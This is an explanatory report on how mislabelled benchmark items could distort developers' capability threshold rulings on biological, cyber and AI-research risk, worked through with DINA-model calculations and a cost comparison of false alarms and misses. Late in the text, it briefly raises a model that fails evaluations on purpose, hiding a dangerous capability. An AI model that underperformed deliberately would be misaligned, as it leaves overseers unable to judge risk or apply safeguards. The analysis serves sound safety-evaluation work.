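For some capabilities, there may be few public items to audit. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. An auditor of those capabilities would depend largely on private tests and on the developers or institutes that hold them.

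## What mapping errors do to capability threshold decisions

A wrong skill label can change a capability threshold decision only to the extent that the decision depends on the test score. The decisions Anthropic and OpenAI made in the second half of 2026 depended less on scores than the cut-offs in their documents suggest.

### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could develop a novel weapon with the model's help instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

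OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has levels called High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools they had in 2021. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this definition is vague about how many novices the model must be able to help.

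These definitions describe what people could do with a model, and none mentions a benchmark score. A developer who relies on a score therefore has to assume that the items require a particular skill and that the threshold is about that skill. A correct Q-matrix supports only the first assumption. The definitions also change, so a test that suited an old definition may not suit the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

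### Rulings on biology

Anthropic ran five kinds of automated biology test on Mythos 5.1 and set a cut-off for "notable capability" on each.

| Test | Threshold | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | CB-1 | All five marking criteria for all ten pathogens | All five criteria for one pathogen |
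| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Passed |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of an existing protein model | Passed |

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but decided that it does not cross CB-2. Judging by the scores alone, the case for CB-2 looks stronger, because the model passed both CB-2 tests and failed one of the CB-1 tests.

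Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether the model has reached the CB-1 threshold, but it had already treated less capable models as having reached it. It also no longer trusts the DNA screening test and plans to drop it, because the automatic marking may reject some valid designs and accept others that would never produce a working virus. Anthropic found this mapping error without fitting a cognitive diagnosis model.

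For CB-2, Anthropic considers the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relied mainly on human evaluators. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, went along with weak questions, sometimes misrepresented earlier findings and drew up laboratory plans that ignored practical limits. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, notes how much the ruling depends on such labour-intensive evaluations.

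In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model justifies this largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology evaluations, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. Comparing models is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake about what the original evaluations measured carries over to the new decision.

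Anthropic's November judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 also drew on work by human teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to write a research plan with the model's help. In one scenario, which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model judges novelty poorly.

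Mowshowitz agrees with the ruling, but wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The cut-off matters for mapping errors too, because if a developer doesn't state one, nobody can work out how large an error would have changed the ruling.

### Rulings on cyberattack and AI research

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cyberattack. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) first cites as evidence a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training and could solve the items from memory, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently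 published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

ExploitBench would miss part of the Critical threshold even if its items were mapped correctly, because they supply the flaw and the threshold requires the model to find one. OpenAI filled this gap with expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A wrong skill label could hardly reverse this ruling, since Astra did much of what the threshold describes. Whether those examples show that it could do the same to "many" systems is a matter of judgement.

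Biology has no equally direct test that a developer could safely run. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous capability is also less well defined in biology than in cybersecurity, so policymakers may be unprepared to decide what should count as dangerous. Threshold decisions in biology therefore have to rely more on proxies, which makes it more important to label correctly the skills those proxies measure.

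Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends even less on test items. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's daily experience with the model, a general capability index, and internal measures of the pace of research.

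METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic did not apply the threshold to Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz disputes that decision, citing a separate METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. Correcting a benchmark's skill labels could not reverse such a finding unless the forecast relied on that benchmark. In 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also described safeguards the company was preparing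 because it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level.

### How many wrong labels change a ruling

Some decisions may still depend on a single score, and a calculation shows how wrong labels would affect them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all labelled "troubleshooting", and an AI system crosses the threshold if it scores at least 0.60. Under the DINA model with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, the system solves 90% of the items for which it has every required skill and 20% of the others.

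Suppose first that 60 of the items really require only recall of textbook facts. A model that can recall facts but can't troubleshoot has an expected score of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

It crosses the threshold for a skill it lacks. If every label had been right, it would have scored 0.20.

Now suppose that all the items do require troubleshooting, but half of them also require reading a figure, such as a photograph of a cell culture. A model that can troubleshoot but can't read figures has an expected score of

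0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

It stays below the threshold although it has the skill of concern. With correct labels and no figures, it would have scored 0.90.

The results for other shares of mislabelled items are:

| Share of items with a wrong label | Recall but no troubleshooting | Troubleshooting but no figure reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.62 |
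| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 (wrongly below) |
| 60% | 0.62 (wrongly crosses) | 0.48 (wrongly below) |
| 80% | 0.76 (wrongly crosses) | 0.34 (wrongly below) |

The ruling on the model that can't troubleshoot is wrong if recall is enough to answer more than 57% of the items. The ruling on the model that can't read figures is wrong if more than 43% of the items require reading figures. Smaller shares distort the scores, but both rulings are still correct.

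For a cut-off c, slip rate s and guess rate g, the two limits are

limit for wrongly crossing = (c − g) / (1 − s − g)

limit for wrongly staying below = (1 − s − c) / (1 − s − g)

The limits always add up to 100%. Moving the cut-off therefore protects against one error exactly as much as it exposes the test to the other:

| Cut-off | Wrongly crosses if recall is enough for more than | Wrongly stays below if figures matter for more than |
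|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 29% of items | 71% of items |
| 0.50 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.70 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 86% | 14% |

Chance makes these limits slightly inexact. With 100 items and independent answers, a model with an expected score of 0.62 would reach 0.60 about 77% of the time, and one with an expected score of 0.55 would do so about 10% of the time.

An evaluator can't tell from the total score which error has occurred. A score of 0.62 could come from the model that can't troubleshoot, on a test where recall is enough for 60% of the items, or from the model that can, on a test where 40% of the items need figures. The two cases call for different rulings. With a corrected Q-matrix, the evaluator could tell them apart by scoring only the items that require troubleshooting and no other skill. On those items, the first model would score about 0.20 and the second about 0.90.

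The evaluator couldn't rely on a score of 0.62 as a sign of wrong labels. The DINA model would predict only those two scores if all the labels were right, but troubleshooting is a matter of degree, and a moderately good troubleshooter might solve the easier 62% of a perfectly labelled test.

### Applying the calculation to real cut-offs

Anthropic's cut-off for VCT, 0.221, is far below recent models' scores. We assume a guess rate of 3%, because the test's strict marking makes random success rare, and keep the slip rate at 10%. A model without troubleshooting skill would then reach the cut-off if recall alone were enough to answer 22% of the questions. It would reach Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 if recall were enough for 63%.

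The limit for error in the other direction is 78%. About 62% of VCT's questions include an image, but even if every image were essential, a good troubleshooter who couldn't read them would score about 0.36 and still pass. A low cut-off therefore makes Anthropic unlikely to overlook a capable model because of the images, but it also makes a model likely to pass with a good deal of textbook recall.

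OpenAI's indicative cut-off of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is harder to cross by recall alone. The test asks for written answers, so if we assume that no guesses are correct, a model that only recalls facts would cross the cut-off if recall were enough for about 40% of the questions. All these figures depend on an invented slip rate and on the DINA model's all-or-nothing rule. Partial knowledge probably raises the guess rate, in which case a model could wrongly cross even if recall were enough for a smaller share of the questions.

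A result is easiest to reverse when the score is close to the cut-off. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of the virology planning tasks, where the cut-off was 0.80, so slightly stricter marking would have reversed the result. For comparison, when Anthropic updated its version of VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and for CB-1 they were, because other evidence supported the same conclusion. But an error of that size could easily have changed the decision of a developer who relied on the planning task alone.

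Refusals that count as wrong answers have the same effect as an omitted skill. With a threshold of 0.60 and a slip rate of 0.1, a fully capable model falls below the threshold once it refuses more than a third of the items. In an assessment of an unreleased model, SecureBio notes that two older models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its biology tests. A fully capable model would score 0.585 if it refused 35% of the items and 0.09 if it refused 90%.

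To deal with refusals, Anthropic runs the tests most prone to them on a version of the model without harmlessness training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

### The costs of false alarms and misses

If a developer wrongly decides that a model is below a capability threshold, the worst outcome is a weapon that kills a great many people, whereas wrongly deciding that it is above the threshold usually means that legitimate users lose access to something useful.

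A simple rule compares the two costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, M the expected cost of leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and F the cost of protecting a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever p is above 1%. If it is only four times as costly, the limit is 20%.

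The usefulness of a corrected Q-matrix depends on how much worse it is to remove safeguards wrongly than to keep them unnecessarily. Suppose removing them wrongly is 99 times as bad, and a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can troubleshoot. If an audit then finds that many of the items require only recall, its evidence would have to favour "can't troubleshoot" by more than 99 to 1 to justify removing the safeguards. The audit example in the previous section produced evidence of only about 4 to 1 when the informative models were near-copies of one another, which would lower the probability from 50% to 20%.

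Evidence that the mapping omitted a skill can matter even when it is much weaker. Suppose low scores have convinced the developer that there is only a 0.6% chance that the model can troubleshoot. The audit then finds that many items also required reading figures, so a model that can troubleshoot would be twice as likely to score this low as the developer had thought. The probability rises to about 1.2%, which is enough to justify safeguards. An auditor with limited time should therefore probably look first for skills that a test requires by accident, at least when the model has scored low.

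False alarms still do harm. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that dangerous work can look like ordinary research, and that blocking the whole subject let Anthropic release the model for other uses. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had cut those blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Virology and toxicology remained restricted. No evidence suggests that a mislabelled benchmark led to the blocks, but they show how an unnecessary threshold ruling could keep biologists from using a model in their work.

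A false alarm can also make the world less safe. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, attackers have more left to exploit. Developers can reduce this risk by giving trusted users separate access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Everyone can use Fable, and organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

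There is no agreed figure for how much worse one kind of mapping error is than the other, and a reasonable person could defend any ratio from ten to one to many thousands to one. The calculation mainly shows that developers should not treat the two kinds alike.

### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Developers often apply safeguards without being sure that a model has crossed the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, and released it under stricter safeguards called ASL-3, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. Later that year, OpenAI treated *ChatGPT agent* as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

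The Astra ruling followed the same pattern. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, then confirmed the ruling on 1 September. If Astra had been below the threshold, the harm would have been a few weeks' delay to some of the work.

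A standard of this kind works like a lower cut-off. If the developer in the earlier example can't rule out troubleshooting skill in any model that scores above 0.40, the model that can't read figures now crosses the cut-off with its score of 0.55. False alarms also become more likely, because a model with no troubleshooting skill now crosses when recall is enough to answer 29% of the items, rather than 57%.

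The standard does not help when an error makes a low score look conclusive. If 80% of the items need figures, the capable troubleshooter scores only 0.34, and the developer may believe it has ruled the skill out. Unnoticed refusals or a model that fails on purpose can have the same effect. Developers would have to ask what else could explain a low score before they accept it, and even a very cautious standard can fail if nobody thinks of the omitted skill.

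Developers don't always treat a higher threshold as crossed when they can't rule it out. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, while calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had applied that standard, it might well have decided differently.

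Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 extra biology safeguards without declaring that either had crossed the threshold. Opus 5.5 has the same restrictions as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These intermediate steps make threshold decisions less sensitive to mapping errors, because a small change in the evidence no longer determines whether a model gets full protection or none.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score near its maximum. In the example, a model that has every skill listed in any plausible Q-matrix scores about 0.90 whichever matrix is right, so correcting the matrix changes neither the score nor the threshold decision.

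High scores are also harder to explain by recall alone. A model that can't troubleshoot could score 0.62 if recall were enough for 60% of the items, but to score 0.85 it would need recall to be enough for 93% of them. An auditor who is sure that at least a fifth of the items require troubleshooting can therefore treat a score of 0.85 as evidence of that skill without checking the rest. But if almost every item were mislabelled and could be answered by recall, the model could score 0.90 without any troubleshooting skill, so even a saturated score would not show that it has the skill.

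After a developer applies safeguards, it has even less reason to correct the table. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. A better map of VCT would now be useful for CB-1 mainly if the company wanted to remove those protections, or if a regulator had to rule on a weaker model from another developer. Smaller open-weight models may still score near the cut-off, where wrong labels matter most.

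The same problem arises in the newer tests that replace the saturated ones. In Anthropic's RNA task, a model receives sequences with unexplained scores and must predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. Success seems to require data analysis and machine learning, and perhaps little biology, since the model isn't told what the scores measure. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, calling the test a necessary but insufficient indicator of the ability to design biological sequences. If it had labelled the test "novel weapon design", Mythos 5.1's good result would have been a serious false alarm.

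### Whether broad evidence makes item maps unnecessary

One could conclude from these rulings that refining Q-matrices is hardly worth the effort. A threshold such as CB-2 concerns a long project with many bottlenecks, and no set of short items covers all of them. Anthropic combines automated tests with expert ratings, planning exercises and outside assessments, and its most important reasons for ruling out CB-2 did not come from test items. An audit of one benchmark might take months, and by then developers may have replaced both the test and the models. Mowshowitz says that marginal rulings depend on "vibes", but thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

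This is a strong reason not to make a threshold depend on one carefully mapped test, but a weaker reason not to check what the tests measure, because several sources of evidence can share a mistake. Suppose three kinds of evaluation each have a 20% chance of wrongly indicating that a model can troubleshoot. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is less than 1%. But if they all go wrong because specialists phrase the questions so clearly that the hard part is already done, that chance could be 20%.

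Evaluations that involve people need skill labels too. In one exercise, five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the strongest general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, conclude that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise.

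The result could also mean that the task, as the graders marked it, did not require much specialist knowledge. Since every team used the model, the scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, which supports the company's interpretation, but their opinion is no substitute for a comparison with teams who worked without it. Whether the task required specialist knowledge is the same kind of question a Q-matrix analyst faces when deciding whether a troubleshooting item requires troubleshooting.

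Expert ratings can also be unstable. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0 out of 4. The experts may have tried different problems, or some may have used the model more skillfully than others. Finding out what each expert asked the model to do might explain the disagreement, which averaging the ratings would hide.

Developers could learn much of what they need without a complete audit. For each score that contributes to a ruling, they could publish the share of labels that would have to be wrong to reverse the ruling, along with the slip and guess rates used to calculate it. If that share is 90%, nobody needs to map the items more carefully, but if it is 15%, a blind review of a few dozen items would take little effort compared with the harm of a wrong ruling.
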